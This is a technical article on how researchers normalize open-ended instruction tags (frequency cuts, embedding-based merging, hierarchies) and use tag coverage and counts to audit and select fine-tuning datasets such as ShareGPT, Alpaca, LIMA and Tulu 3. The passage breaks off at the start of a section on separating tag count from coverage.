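Researchers filter and merge raw tags before counting them, so two researchers could start with the same raw tags and still disagree about which dataset is more diverse. Each step of this normalization has settings that researchers choose largely by judgement. These settings probably affect tag coverage a great deal and tag counts somewhat less. The published tests of normalization measure how well a router or a fine-tuned chatbot performs, so they provide little direct evidence of either effect.

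### What a frequency cut removes

InsTag's first step deletes every tag with fewer than 20 uses. If there were 100,000 distinct tags to begin with, this removed over 90% of them, but a smaller share of tag uses, because the deleted tags were rare. If the deleted tags averaged three uses each, they accounted for about 270,000 uses. ChatGPT tagged roughly 770,000 queries, so at four tags per query there would be about 3 million uses in total, and the cut would remove only 9% of them. The average number of tags per query would fall slightly, while the vocabulary, which is the denominator of tag coverage, would shrink by a factor of more than ten.

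Many of the deleted tags were probably noise. A model that writes millions of tags will produce one-off wordings such as *request for some further information*, along with misreadings and badly formatted output. Keeping these would make a dataset look more diverse whenever the tagger phrased something unusually.

But an auditor would look for gaps among the rare tags. If only 15 instructions in the whole collection ask for braille transcription, the cut deletes the tag, and a dataset with all 15 looks the same as one with none. Comparing the deleted tags with the surviving ones would help to separate redundant tags from those that record a distinct intention. *Request for some further information* has an obvious equivalent among the surviving tags, but *braille transcription* probably doesn't. Reading a few hundred deleted tags would give a rough idea of the proportions, but Lu and colleagues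 report no such check.

The cut also favours large datasets, because it counts uses across the whole collection. A tag that appears in only one dataset needs 20 uses to be kept, which is 2% of LIMA's 1,000 instructions but about 0.04% of Alpaca's 52,000. A small dataset with unusual content could therefore lose most of the tags that make it unusual. Its coverage would also depend on which other datasets the researchers included, since a tag with 12 uses in LIMA is kept if another dataset has eight more.

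For Infinity Instruct Subject, Du and colleagues merged similar tags before deleting those with fewer than 100 uses. This order is better for rare intentions because it adds up the uses of a tag's variants before applying the cutoff. The higher threshold is also less strict than it looks, since they had far more data.

| Pipeline | Items tagged | Minimum uses | Minimum per million items | When the cut happens | Final vocabulary |
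|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsTag | About 770,000 | 20 | 26 | Before merging | 6,587 |
| TagRouter | 95,559 | 5 | 52 | Before merging | 1,601 |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | About 7 million | 100 | 14 | After merging | 21,378 |

The cutoff of 100 uses fits awkwardly with the rule Du and colleagues used to find rare instructions. They accepted any instruction with a tag used fewer than 200 times, plus a random 30% of those with a tag used 200 to 500 times. If they counted uses in the same pool for both purposes, an instruction whose only unusual tag had 100 uses qualified as rare, but one whose only unusual tag had 99 uses didn't, because that tag had been removed as noise.

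### Why the vocabularies can't be compared

Infinity Instruct Subject has about three times as many tags as InsTag (21,378 compared with 6,587), but its data isn't necessarily three times as varied. Du and colleagues tagged about nine times as much data, used a different model and asked for knowledge and skills instead of intentions. They also assigned tags in both Chinese and English, and it is unclear whether the total includes both. They normalized the tags differently too, which would have produced a different vocabulary even from the same raw tags.

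Coverage percentages based on the two vocabularies aren't comparable either, and no conversion factor can make them so. Suppose a cutoff of 20 occurrences leaves 1,000 tags, of which a general chat dataset contains 800 and a medical dataset 300. Lowering the cutoff to 5 restores another 4,000 tags, of which the chat dataset contains 400 and the medical dataset 1,800, because much of the rare vocabulary is medical. The chat dataset's coverage falls from 80% to 24%, while the medical dataset's rises from 30% to 42%.

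| | 1,000 common tags | All 5,000 tags |
|---|---|---|
| Chat dataset | 80% | 24% |
| Medical dataset | 30% | 42% |

Both columns use the same instructions and raw tags, but they rank the two datasets by diversity in opposite order. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first column measures the range of common requests and the second gives much more weight to specialist ones. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only when reported with its tag vocabulary, and comparisons should use datasets tagged and normalized together.

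### Which tags count as synonyms

Du and colleagues merged tags in two passes. They first embedded the tags with the BGE model, grouped those with a cosine similarity above 0.91, and kept the most frequent tag in each group. This merges pairs such as *math calculation* and *mathematical calculation*. They then ran DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that InsTag also uses, with a maximum distance of 0.47 and a minimum cluster size of two.

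A distance of 0.47 sounds very loose, and as a cosine distance it would mean merging tags with a similarity of only 0.53. More likely, it is the ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. In that case the equivalent cosine similarity is

1 − 0.47² / 2 ≈ 0.89

which is just below the 0.91 of the first pass. Du and colleagues say they chose both thresholds from empirical observations, but they don't report which alternatives they tried or how the results differed.

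Even with a threshold of 0.89, DBSCAN can merge tags that are much less similar than that. Suppose a vocabulary contains *summarization*, *paraphrasing* and *translation*, with these invented similarities:

- *summarization* and *paraphrasing*: 0.91
- *paraphrasing* and *translation*: 0.90
- *summarization* and *translation*: 0.78

DBSCAN puts *summarization*, *translation* and *paraphrasing* in one cluster because *paraphrasing* is close enough to both of the others, even though *summarization* and *translation* aren't synonyms and their similarity is well below the threshold. If the cluster takes the name *summarization*, a dataset that contains only summaries gets the same tag as one that contains only translations, so an auditor can no longer tell from the tags that the first dataset has no translation in it.

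The minimum cluster size affects how easily such chains form. With a minimum of two, a tag needs only one close neighbour to extend a cluster. With a minimum of five, *paraphrasing* could link the other two only if it had at least four close neighbours, but genuine pairs of synonyms would also stay unmerged.

A stricter similarity threshold reduces how dissimilar the tags in a chain can be. If the similarity between neighbouring tags is at least *s*, the similarity between the ends of a three-tag chain can be as low as 2*s*² − 1. This is 0.58 for a threshold of 0.89 and about 0.81 for 0.95, which is probably what InsTag used. The ends of longer chains can be less similar. InsTag's clustering removed only 570 tags, or 8% of those remaining at that point, so chaining can't have changed its vocabulary much. Du and colleagues give no counts from before and after clustering, so the effect on their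 tags is harder to judge.

The embedding model matters as much as the threshold. Suppose one model gives *encryption* and *decryption* a similarity of 0.93, because the words look alike and appear in similar texts, but gives *email writing* and *correspondence* only 0.71. Another model might give the same pairs 0.84 and 0.92. At a threshold of 0.9, the first model would merge only the two opposite tasks, and the second only the two near synonyms. Both remove one tag, so the difference wouldn't show in the size of the vocabulary.

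A similarity threshold chosen for one embedding model also may not suit another. If unrelated phrases typically have a similarity of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, 0.9 is a much weaker requirement in the second. InsTag used PhraseBERT, so its threshold can't be compared directly with the one for BGE. Lu and colleagues suggest that other embedding models and clustering algorithms would also work, but they don't report trying any.

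The algorithm that Chen and colleagues print for TagRouter, by contrast, clusters the tags of one query at a time. If a cluster has more than two tags, it repeatedly removes the one least similar to the others until two remain. This reduces repetition within a query, but it never compares *email writing* on one query with *email drafting* on another. It may also remove the most informative tag. From *translation*, *text translation* and *legal translation*, it would probably drop *legal translation*. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues describe this step as consolidating tags into broader categories, so their program may do more than the printed version.

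### Merging tags that occur together

InsTag's last step merges tags that nearly always appear together. Lu and colleagues found such tags mainly in mathematics and programming, so merging lowers the tag counts, and therefore the measured complexity, of those datasets more than those of ordinary chat.

Suppose a programming dataset averages 5.0 tags per instruction, and half its instructions have one pair of tags such as *loop* and *for loop*. Merging the pairs lowers the average to 4.5. In a chat dataset with an average of 4.6, only one instruction in 20 has such a pair, so its average falls to 4.55. Measured by average tag count, the programming dataset goes from being more complex than the chat dataset to slightly less complex.

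The lower figure is more accurate if the paired tags are redundant, like *loop* and *for loop*, but too low if they name separate tasks, such as translation and summarization in a template that always includes both.

When two tags are redundant, keeping the more specific one loses less information. An instruction tagged *for loop* almost certainly involves a loop, so removing *loop* loses almost no information. Keeping only *loop* would make it impossible to tell a *for loop* from a *while loop*. Since InsTag applies its rules recursively, always keeping the general tag could also merge *for loop* into *loop* and then into *programming*.

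Du and colleagues don't describe a step for handling tags that occur together, although they treated instructions with more than four tags as requiring several skills. A simple fractions problem could therefore be counted as requiring several skills if it were tagged *arithmetic*, *fractions*, *numerical reasoning*, *mathematical problem solving* and *quantitative analysis*, and these tags weren't similar enough for the earlier steps to merge.

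### Tests with and without normalization

Chen and colleagues tested two parts of TagRouter's processing, normalization and alignment. Alignment replaces any tag outside the final vocabulary with the most similar tag inside it. They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that shows how often the chosen chatbot's answer wins or ties in a judge's comparison as the system sends more queries to the larger, more expensive model.

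Both steps improved routing, but once the tags were normalized, alignment added only 0.0001 to the AUC, bringing the full system to 0.7610. The test set had 890 queries, so changing the verdict on one query at every point on the curve would move the AUC by about 0.0011. The gain from alignment is about a tenth of that, which is effectively zero. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that a router can skip alignment when speed matters.

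Unmerged synonyms can still distort an audit of coverage, even where they don't affect routing. A router needs only a record of which chatbot does better on queries with each tag. Chen and colleagues found that the same chatbot tended to do better across tags with similar meanings. For example, the larger model did better on several tags related to travel. If it does better on both *trip planning* and *travel planning*, it makes no difference to routing which one the tagger writes. In a measure of coverage, however, the two tags would count as different kinds of request.

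The ablations for TACOS, which selects training data, are less informative about normalization. He et al. compared chatbots trained on data from the full system with those trained on data from reduced versions. The full system won 1,310 of 2,060 comparisons and lost 580 against a version without open tagging. It won 1,175 and lost 403 against a version that embedded the original instructions instead of tags.

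These results are evidence that tagging helped, but neither version used raw tags in place of normalized ones, so normalization could have added nothing or even done some harm. He and colleagues also say that normalization preserved diversity while greatly reducing the number of tags. The smaller number doesn't show that diversity was preserved, since deleting rare intentions would lower the count just as effectively as merging synonyms. They do have a practical reason to normalize, since clustering 50,000 tags takes much more computing than clustering fewer.

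Researchers could test coverage directly by reusing existing raw tags, without any new calls to the tagger. Combining four frequency cuts, three similarity thresholds and two embedding models, each with and without the merging of tags that occur together, would give 48 vocabularies. If one dataset had higher coverage than another in nearly all of them, the choice of settings wouldn't matter much for that comparison. If the order changed in a third of them, researchers couldn't reasonably call either dataset more diverse based on its tags.

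### Arranging tags in a tree

Merging requires choosing a level of detail, since *matrix decomposition* and *linear algebra* either become one tag or remain two unrelated ones. A hierarchy avoids this choice by keeping the specific tags and grouping them under broader ones. Du and colleagues built a simple two-level hierarchy. GPT-4 summarized the 1,000 most frequent tags into broad domains, and Qwen2.5-72B assigned each of the 21,378 tags to a domain. Because the domains came from less than 5% of the vocabulary, a subject with only rarer tags couldn't get its own domain.

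Niu and colleagues built a tree with ten levels for TAGS, starting from the tags of 7 million samples. They used K-means, an algorithm that divides items into a preset number of clusters by assigning each one to the nearest centre. K-means doesn't form chains as DBSCAN does, but it has to put every tag somewhere, even if no cluster suits it. A language model, Qwen3-30B, therefore corrects the clusters in four steps:

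1. It summarizes each cluster as a topic.
2. It removes topics that duplicate each other.
3. It reassigns tags that are in the wrong cluster.
4. It renames the topics to fit their corrected contents.

For example, K-means might group *LU decomposition*, *singular value decomposition* and *decomposition reaction* because they share a word. The model could summarize the cluster as *Decomposition methods*, find no duplicate, move *decomposition reaction* to a chemistry topic, and rename what remains *Matrix decomposition*. The topics are then clustered in the next round, so *Matrix decomposition* might end up under *Linear algebra*, and that under *Mathematics*.

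The first round reduced the data to 10,000 clusters, so even the lowest level of the tree is less detailed than the raw tags. Niu and colleagues report no frequency cut, so rare tags probably join the nearest cluster instead of disappearing. This is an improvement if *braille transcription* joins *accessibility*, but not if it joins *audio transcription*. A tree would also let an auditor report coverage at several levels and show whether a dataset lacks whole subjects or only details within them.

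An LLM judge rated samples from the tree. It accepted the topic names of 49 of 50 clusters (98%) and the placement of 192 of 200 tags under their parents (96%). Allowing for sampling error, the acceptance rates across the whole tree could be from about 90% to over 99% for names and from 92% to 98% for placements.

The tests were fairly lenient. For placements, the prompt tells the judge to accept any tag that is a subtopic, component or relevant instance of its parent, and to reject tags that are unrelated or clearly wrong. *Quadratic equations* would pass under *Algebra*, and presumably also under *Mathematics* or even *Science*, so the test can't show whether a tag is in the best place. It also can't detect two branches for the same subject, because the judge sees only one parent and one child at a time. Duplicate branches are the more serious problem for coverage, because the same subject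 would be counted twice.

Niu and colleagues measured how well the judge agreed with people when they evaluated their tagger, but they don't report this for the tree, or how often the judge accepted deliberately misplaced tags. The ratings are decent evidence that most of the tree makes sense, but much weaker evidence that the four correction steps were necessary, because there is no score for plain K-means.

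The tree itself made little difference to the chatbots that Niu and colleagues trained on the selected data. Their average benchmark score was 63.93 with the tree and 63.52 with the same specific tags in a flat network. Most of the gain was on open-ended questions, where the score rose from 47.00 to 47.79. The average for knowledge and reasoning tests rose only from 80.05 to 80.08. Changing one parameter of the selection formula from 0.85 to 0.90 lowered the overall average by 0.62 points, more than removing the tree did.

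## What tags show about popular fine-tuning datasets

Lu and colleagues audited public datasets as part of their work on InsTag and found that ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, was the most diverse. It had nearly every tag found in the other datasets. Its lead probably comes partly from size, because a bigger dataset will contain more distinct tags even if its instructions are no more varied. But size can't explain Alpaca's poor result, because its 52,000 instructions had fewer distinct tags than 6,000 random samples from a mix of broader datasets.

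### Coverage, count and recall

Suppose dataset A consists of four everyday requests and dataset B of two arithmetic problems.

| Dataset | Instruction | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| A | List three healthy breakfast foods | *food recommendation*, *quantity*, *health* |
| A | Write a polite email to my landlord | *email writing*, *politeness* |
| A | Suggest a quick dinner | *food recommendation* |
| A | How can I sleep better? | *health*, *advice* |
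| B | How many eggs are in five boxes of six? | *mathematics*, *word problem*, *quantity* |
| B | Anna ate a quarter of a cake. How much is left? | *mathematics*, *word problem*, *fractions* |

A third dataset contributes the tag *translation*, so the whole vocabulary has ten tags.

Tag coverage, the measure of diversity, is

coverage(D) = distinct tags in D / tags in the whole vocabulary

A has six distinct tags and B has four, so their coverage is 60% and 40%.

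Tag count, the measure of complexity, is

count(D) = total tags on D's instructions / number of instructions in D

This is 8/4 = 2 for A and 6/2 = 3 for B. B is therefore less diverse than A but more complex.

Tag recall compares two datasets directly:

recall of B by A = distinct tags in both A and B / distinct tags in B

The only shared tag is *quantity*, so A has one of B's four tags (25%) and B has one of A's six (17%). Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.5, the ratio of A's distinct tags to B's. Readers can therefore use a pair of recalls to work out which dataset has more distinct tags, and by what factor, even if nobody has published the totals.

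### The 2023 datasets

Lu and colleagues reported recall for every pair among 15 datasets. The table compares ShareGPT with the other 14. WizardLM appears twice because its creators had ChatGPT rewrite instructions from both Alpaca and ShareGPT.

| Dataset | Contents | Share of ShareGPT's tags it has | Share of its tags that ShareGPT has |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (sample) | Generated conversations | 89% | 97% |
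| WizardLM (ShareGPT) | Rewritten instructions | 85% | 98% |
| WizardLM (Alpaca) | Rewritten instructions | 82% | 97% |
| OpenChat v1 | 8,000 conversations | 68% | 100% |
| Alpaca | 52,000 generated instructions | 60% | 99% |
| FLAN | Tasks from templates | 38% | 99% |
| Dolly | 15,000 human-written prompts | 34% | 99% |
| OpenAssistant | Crowdsourced conversations | 28% | 100% |
| LIMA | 1,000 curated prompts | 15% | 100% |
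| GSM8K | Mathematics | 11% | 99% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 8% | 96% |
| DMCC | Programming | 6% | 90% |
| MBPP | Programming | 4% | 100% |
| DrRepair | Program repair | 4% | 83% |

ShareGPT, UltraChat and the two versions of WizardLM cover most of the tag vocabulary. Together they had 6,398 tags. UltraChat and the WizardLM versions add only a few percent to ShareGPT's total, so ShareGPT alone must have had about 6,000.

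Some of this overlap was inevitable. OpenChat v1 is a subset of ShareGPT, limited to conversations with GPT-4, so ShareGPT has all its tags. WizardLM (ShareGPT) also started from ShareGPT's instructions. UltraChat is more informative because it used no human queries and still had 89% of ShareGPT's tags. It covered technical subjects less well, with 77% of MATH's tags and 63% of DrRepair's.

The recalls are good evidence that tags distinguish subjects. LIMA has nearly twice as many distinct tags as MATH but contains only 31% of GSM8K's tags, while MATH contains 45%. If tags were unrelated to subject matter, the dataset with more tags would probably have had the higher recall.

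A dataset with high recall of a specialist dataset's tags can't necessarily replace it. Alpaca has 87% of GSM8K's tags and 82% of MATH's, but the Alpaca-13b model scored only 1.05 out of 10 on the mathematics questions in MT-Bench. No model of that size and generation did well on them, and the best of the similar models that Lu and colleagues list, WizardLM-13b, scored 3.75. Still, recall doesn't measure how often a tag appears, so one Alpaca instruction about fractions counts as much as a thousand.

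### Complexity and rewriting

WizardLM is a useful check on both measures because its creators rewrote existing instructions to make them more complicated. Lu and colleagues found that the rewritten Alpaca had a higher tag count and higher coverage than the original. Judging by the recall figures, it had about 1.4 times as many distinct tags.

The higher count is what a measure of complexity should show, at least when the rewriting adds explicit requirements.

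Coverage tends to rise with the number of tags per instruction, because an instruction with five tags has more chances to include a rare one than an instruction with two. Rewriting may therefore have raised coverage without introducing new subjects. It also lost some tags. The new version has only 94% of Alpaca's tags, the same share as UltraChat, which wasn't derived from Alpaca.

The mathematics and programming datasets had low coverage, which makes sense for collections of one kind of exercise. They also had relatively high counts, but these are harder to trust because merging may not have removed all of ChatGPT's redundant tags for such exercises.

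Lu and colleagues also observe that, apart from these specialist sets, larger datasets were both more diverse and more complex. The greater diversity could be a side effect of size, since doubling a dataset with similar instructions will usually add some distinct tags. But doubling won't systematically change the average number of tags per instruction, so the higher averages of the large datasets must come from their contents or from how ChatGPT tagged them.

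### How coverage grows with size

Suppose a tag appears on a share *p* of a dataset's instructions. The probability that *n* randomly drawn instructions all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all tags gives the expected number of distinct tags:

expected distinct tags in n draws = Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula assumes drawing with replacement, which makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the dataset. It holds even if some tags tend to occur together, because the expected total is the sum of the separate probabilities.

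Common tags appear in almost any sample, but rare tags usually appear only in large samples. A tag on 1% of instructions has a 63% chance of appearing in 100 draws and is almost certain to appear in 1,000. A tag on 0.01% of instructions has a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws and a 99% chance in 50,000.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a small dataset has 1,000 instructions drawn from a source with 400 tags, each appearing on 0.5% of instructions. A large dataset has 50,000 instructions drawn from a source with 20 common tags, each on 9% of instructions, and 600 rare tags, each on 0.02%. Both datasets average about two tags per instruction.

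| | Expected distinct tags, full size | Expected distinct tags, 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Small dataset | 397 | 397 |
| Large dataset | 620 | 129 |

The large dataset has more kinds of request in total, but a batch of 1,000 from it is much more repetitive. A developer who plans to train on everything might care more about the first column. The second column is better for comparing how much variety different ways of collecting instructions produce.

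Dataset size had a substantial effect on tag coverage in InsTag's own data. For their training experiments, Lu and colleagues pooled the four broadest datasets into 306,044 samples. Random subsets of 6,000 samples, about 2% of the pool, contained 71.9% of the pool's tags on average. Many of the differences between datasets in the audit are no larger than this 28-percentage-point drop.

The 6,000 random samples also provide a rough benchmark for the smaller datasets. They contained about 4,600 distinct tags (71.9% of 6,398), while Alpaca had roughly 3,700 (about 61% as many as ShareGPT). The comparison is fair to Alpaca even though some samples in the pool are whole conversations, because Alpaca had far more tag uses in total. The samples averaged about 4.5 tags each, or 27,000 uses, while Alpaca would have had over 100,000 even at two tags per instruction. So Alpaca covered a narrower range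 of intentions than the pool.

LIMA's low coverage is harder to interpret. It had about 900 distinct tags in 1,000 prompts. The number of distinct tags grows more slowly as samples are added, so 1,000 random samples from the pool would have at least a sixth of the 4,600 tags, or about 770, and probably many more. LIMA therefore shows no sign of unusual breadth for its size, though the frequency filter may have removed a larger share of its tags than of the bigger datasets' tags.

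Size comparisons also depend on whether conversations or queries are counted. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) lists ShareGPT at 62,000 conversations with an average of 3.42 turns each. That makes about 212,000 queries, four times as many as in Alpaca, although ShareGPT has only about 20% more conversations. If OpenChat's 8,000 conversations were about as long, they contained about 27,000 queries, around half of Alpaca's total, and OpenChat still had more distinct tags.

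A comparison of datasets at equal size might rank them differently. *From Real to Synthetic* measured lexical diversity, the variety of words, in 10,000 random samples from each dataset. Alpaca scored 64.08, higher than ShareGPT at 59.86 and a version of WizardLM's data at 60.19. WildChat, another collection of real conversations, scored 86.58. Lexical diversity isn't the same as diversity of intentions, and ShareGPT's turns were over four times as long as Alpaca's, which can affect such scores. Still, the difference in rankings is a good reason to measure tag coverage on equal samples. Lu and colleagues don't report this for the individual datasets.

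### The link to chatbot scores

Lu and colleagues argue that diverse and complex data leads to better chatbots. In their plot, ShareGPT, UltraChat and OpenChat v1 have high coverage and high tag counts, and chatbots trained on these datasets did well on AlpacaEval. Alpaca has a lower tag count, and its chatbot did badly.

This is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in their responses. Alpaca's responses came from text-davinci-003, the model that chatbots are compared against on AlpacaEval. A small model trained to imitate it would be unlikely to win most comparisons, however varied the instructions were. OpenChat's training responses all came from GPT-4, a much stronger model. This difference could explain most of the 59-point gap between their win rates.

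OpenChat and Vicuna make a somewhat cleaner comparison, since both started from the same base model and used ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna-13b-v1.1 used about 70,000 conversations, while OpenChat used only 8,000, with about two thirds of the tags. But MT-Bench and AlpacaEval rank the two chatbots in opposite orders, so whether the broader dataset looks better depends on the benchmark.

The audited datasets also weren't always the ones the chatbots were trained on. Vicuna's exact data wasn't public, so Lu and colleagues used a reproduction. For WizardLM, they tagged the second version of the data, which has more than the 70,000 examples they list for the WizardLM-13b chatbot. A convincing test would be to train the same model on different selections of instructions, with responses of similar quality.

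### Infinity Instruct's tags

Du and colleagues grouped the tags from their much larger pool into 25 domains, such as programming, mathematics, law, and life skills, and plotted the distribution of their new dataset, Infinity Instruct Subject, across them. The plot shows roughly what the dataset contains, but some domains overlap. A logic puzzle could belong to *Logic and Reasoning*, *Problem Solving and Support* or *Open Task Completion*, so a domain's share depends partly on how the tagger chooses between overlapping domains.

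Their selection of seed instructions is also an indirect audit of the older datasets. Besides applying their rules for rare tags and high tag counts, they accepted instructions on which a language model had a high training loss or improved little after training. The table shows how much of each of four datasets they kept.

| Dataset | Approximate size | Kept as seeds | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
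| LIMA | 1,000 | 712 | 71% |
| Dolly | 15,000 | 10,307 | 69% |
| Alpaca, with GPT-4 responses | 52,000 | 13,490 | 26% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 61,873 | 9% |

LIMA had very low coverage in InsTag's audit, but it has the highest share of instructions that Du and colleagues considered informative. Both results can hold because a dataset can consist largely of informative instructions and still cover few tags. The shares are only a rough guide because two of the four selection rules don't use tags, and Du and colleagues may have removed duplicates or included only part of WildChat before tagging.

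They also found a pattern in how tags occur together. They define a tag's degree, *d*, as the number of other tags that appear with it on at least one instruction. The share of tags with a given degree approximately follows a power law:

P(d) ∝ d^(−γ)

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −γ. If γ were 2, for example, tags with 10 partners would be 100 times as common as tags with 100 partners. Most tags have few partners, while a small number, perhaps including *data analysis*, appear with many others.

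Du and colleagues interpret this as evidence of core skills that connect many rarer ones, and compare the structure to that of the internet. A simpler explanation is that common tags have more chances to appear with different tags. A tag used 10,000 times, with three other tags each time, has 30,000 chances to form a new pair, while a tag used 100 times has only 300. If a few tags are very common and most are rare, degrees will be very uneven even if the tags are unrelated.

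A fair test would shuffle the tags among instructions, keeping each tag's frequency and the number of tags per instruction, and check whether the power law still appears. If it did, the pattern would mostly reflect how common the tags are. The paper doesn't report such a test. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is also fairly weak evidence for a power law, because other long-tailed distributions can look similar.

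The paper also suggests that this pattern supports a theory that language models improve predictably with more data because the skills in the data follow a power law. This support is tentative at best, because the number of other tags a tag appears with isn't the same as how often a model needs the skill that tag names.

Du and colleagues switched from tags to embeddings to compare datasets. They rightly used equal samples, taking 20,000 instructions each from Alpaca, Magpie, LMSYS-Chat (a collection of real conversations) and their own dataset. They projected the embeddings onto a flat map and measured how evenly the instructions spread over its 40,000 cells. Their dataset scored 5.02, Magpie 4.98, LMSYS-Chat 4.65 and Alpaca 4.37. Alpaca again looks narrow. The difference between the top two is too small to mean much, especially since flattening embeddings into two dimensions distorts the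 distances between them.

### How often each task occurs

Coverage doesn't measure the balance between subjects. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) measured it directly in *Fixing It in Post*, an audit of two newer datasets of about a million samples each, Tulu 3's fine-tuning mixture from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolTalk from Hugging Face. Llama-3.3-70B assigned each sample a main task from a closed list of 12, using prompts adapted from Magpie, a system for generating and labelling instruction data.

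| | Tulu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | About 10% | About 30% |
| Conversations with more than one turn | 5% | 70% |
| English | 95% | 99% |

Category frequencies differ clearly between the two datasets, with Tulu 3 leaning towards mathematics and SmolTalk towards writing and conversation. Coverage couldn't distinguish them because, with only 12 categories, both would almost certainly have 100% coverage.

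The labels also describe a dataset's contents better than the names of its sources do. Mathematics sources make up only 4.6% of SmolTalk, but the tagger found mathematics in 23% of the samples. Much of the rest must come from a collection of reasoning problems and from general-purpose sources that include some mathematics.

With such a coarse list, though, the 36% doesn't measure variety within mathematics. Open tags with their frequencies would show both variety and balance. InsTag's method already produces these frequencies, but its diversity measure doesn't use them.

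### Languages and responses

InsTag's prompt requests tags in English, so a request for a recipe in Spanish should get the same tags as one in English. This makes datasets easier to compare, but a multilingual dataset such as OpenAssistant gains no coverage from its range of languages. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly analysed English data and that their conclusions may not extend to other languages.

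Even a direct count of languages can be unreliable. Djuhera and colleagues report that Tulu 3 is 95% English, but 10% of their annotated version comes from Aya, a multilingual collection. Either at least half of the Aya samples are in English, or the tagger mislabelled some of them. Checking a few hundred Aya samples by hand would settle the question.

InsTag's tags also don't measure response quality. The original Alpaca and the version with GPT-4 responses have the same instructions, so they have the same coverage and tag count, though the GPT-4 version is probably much better training data. Djuhera and colleagues rated responses and found that clear single-turn instructions tended to have better ones. However, they scored single-turn responses with a reward model and longer conversations with an LLM judge on a scale from 0 to 5. Since Tulu 3 is mostly single-turn and SmolTalk mostly isn't,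 these scores can't show which dataset has better responses overall.

Such ratings also depend on the judge. When Djuhera and colleagues had two models rate the quality of instructions in 30,000 samples from each dataset, Qwen2-72B rated far more of them "excellent" than Llama-3.3-70B did. The researchers considered Qwen biased and chose Llama because its ratings were more spread out. That is reasonable for filtering data, but without human ratings it isn't clear which model was more accurate.

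Researchers have also applied open tags to newer datasets, but mainly to select training data. Niu and colleagues tagged all 939,000 samples in Tulu 3's mixture to choose a small subset. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) used InsTag's approach to tag 650,000 WildChat conversations and Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, then kept four broad topics, including problem solving and creativity, and limited the number of instructions per tag. Tags like these could support a much better audit than the one from 2023. Anyone with them could draw equal samples from each dataset and report the number of distinct tags and how often each occurs, without paying to tag the data again.

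## Does choosing training data by tags give better models?

In 2023, Lu and colleagues trained a clearly better chatbot on 6,000 samples chosen by their InsTag tags than on 6,000 chosen at random. Later researchers who repeated the comparison mostly found smaller gains, and in a few cases losses. Tags have helped more when combined with separate quality scores. It is unclear how much of the original advantage came from what the tags mean, because long conversations get more tags, and long training samples tend to help for other reasons.

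### Complexity-first diverse sampling

Lu and colleagues' selection method sorts all samples by number of tags, highest first, and works down the list, taking only samples that have at least one tag not yet covered in the current pass. If the list runs out before the quota is full, the method clears its record of covered tags and starts again at the top with the remaining samples.

Suppose the pool has five samples:

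| Sample | Tags | Number of tags |
|---|---|---|
| A. Write Flask routes for a blog | *web development*, *CRUD operation*, *JSON data format*, *error handling* | 4 |
| B. My web form returns broken JSON | *web development*, *JSON data format*, *error handling* | 3 |
| C. List three healthy breakfast foods | *food recommendation*, *quantity*, *health* | 3 |
| D. Write a polite email to my landlord | *email writing*, *politeness* | 2 |
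| E. Suggest a quick dinner | *food recommendation* | 1 |

With a quota of three, the method takes A, skips B because A already has all of B's tags, and then takes C and D. Together, the three chosen samples cover all nine tags in the pool, and they average 3 tags each, compared with 2.6 for the whole pool. Choosing by tag count alone would have given A, B and C and left out email.

With a quota of four, the first pass still ends with three samples because E adds no new tags. The second pass starts with an empty record and takes B, which comes before E on the list. Sorting therefore favours samples with many tags, and the rule about new tags stops near-copies of A from filling the quota.

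Lu and colleagues applied this method to their pool of 306,044 samples from WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT. The 6,000 selected samples together covered every tag in the pool and averaged 16.56 tags each, compared with 4.48 for the whole pool.

### The 2023 results

They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model from early 2023, and had GPT-4 mark its answers on MT-Bench.

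| Training samples | Chosen by tags | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.92 | – |
| 5,000 | 6.33 | – |
| 6,000 | 6.44 | 5.76 |
| 10,000 | 6.34 | 6.27 |
| 16,000 | 6.31 | – |
| 153,000 | – | 6.23 |

The model trained on the 6,000 chosen samples scored 0.68 higher than one trained on a random set of the same size, and 0.23 higher than one trained on the whole pool, which scored 6.21. It also scored slightly higher than Vicuna-13b-v1.3 (6.39), which was trained on 125,000 samples, although Vicuna did better on AlpacaEval, with 82.1% to 75.8%.

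At 10,000 samples, selecting by tags beat random selection by only 0.07 on MT-Bench. The benchmark has 80 questions, each with one follow-up, and each answer is marked out of ten, so the difference is about 11 marks in total over 160 answers. The random scores are also odd, because going from 6,000 to 10,000 samples added 0.51 and the next 296,000 added nothing.

One of the two random sets may have been unusually good or bad. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained the same base model on random samples from almost the same pool and got 5.84 with 6,000 samples and 6.03 with 10,000. This suggests that Lu and colleagues' 5.76 was typical and their 6.27 was lucky. If so, the real advantage at 10,000 samples was nearer 0.3. This is only a rough check, because the two groups may have trained their models somewhat differently.

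Lu and colleagues give their best result as 6.44 ± 0.04, but the margin reflects only the variation in GPT-4's scoring of the same model, which it marked three times at 6.49, 6.46 and 6.38. Training the model again, or drawing another 6,000 random samples, could change the score by much more. Liu and colleagues report two random baselines of 6,000 samples from a second, weaker pool, which scored 4.93 and 4.34. If they trained both models in the same way, chance alone can produce a gap almost as large as InsTag's 0.68.

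The peak at 6,000 samples is also uncertain, because the decline from 6.44 to 6.31 with more data could easily be noise. Lu and colleagues conclude that a small, diverse and complex subset can produce excellent results, which seems right, since every tag-selected set of 5,000 or more samples did better than the full pool.

### Separating count from coverage

The chosen samples had more tags per sample and higher tag coverage than random ones, so Lu and colleagues ran two more experiments, each using sets of 6,000 samples, to separate the two effects.

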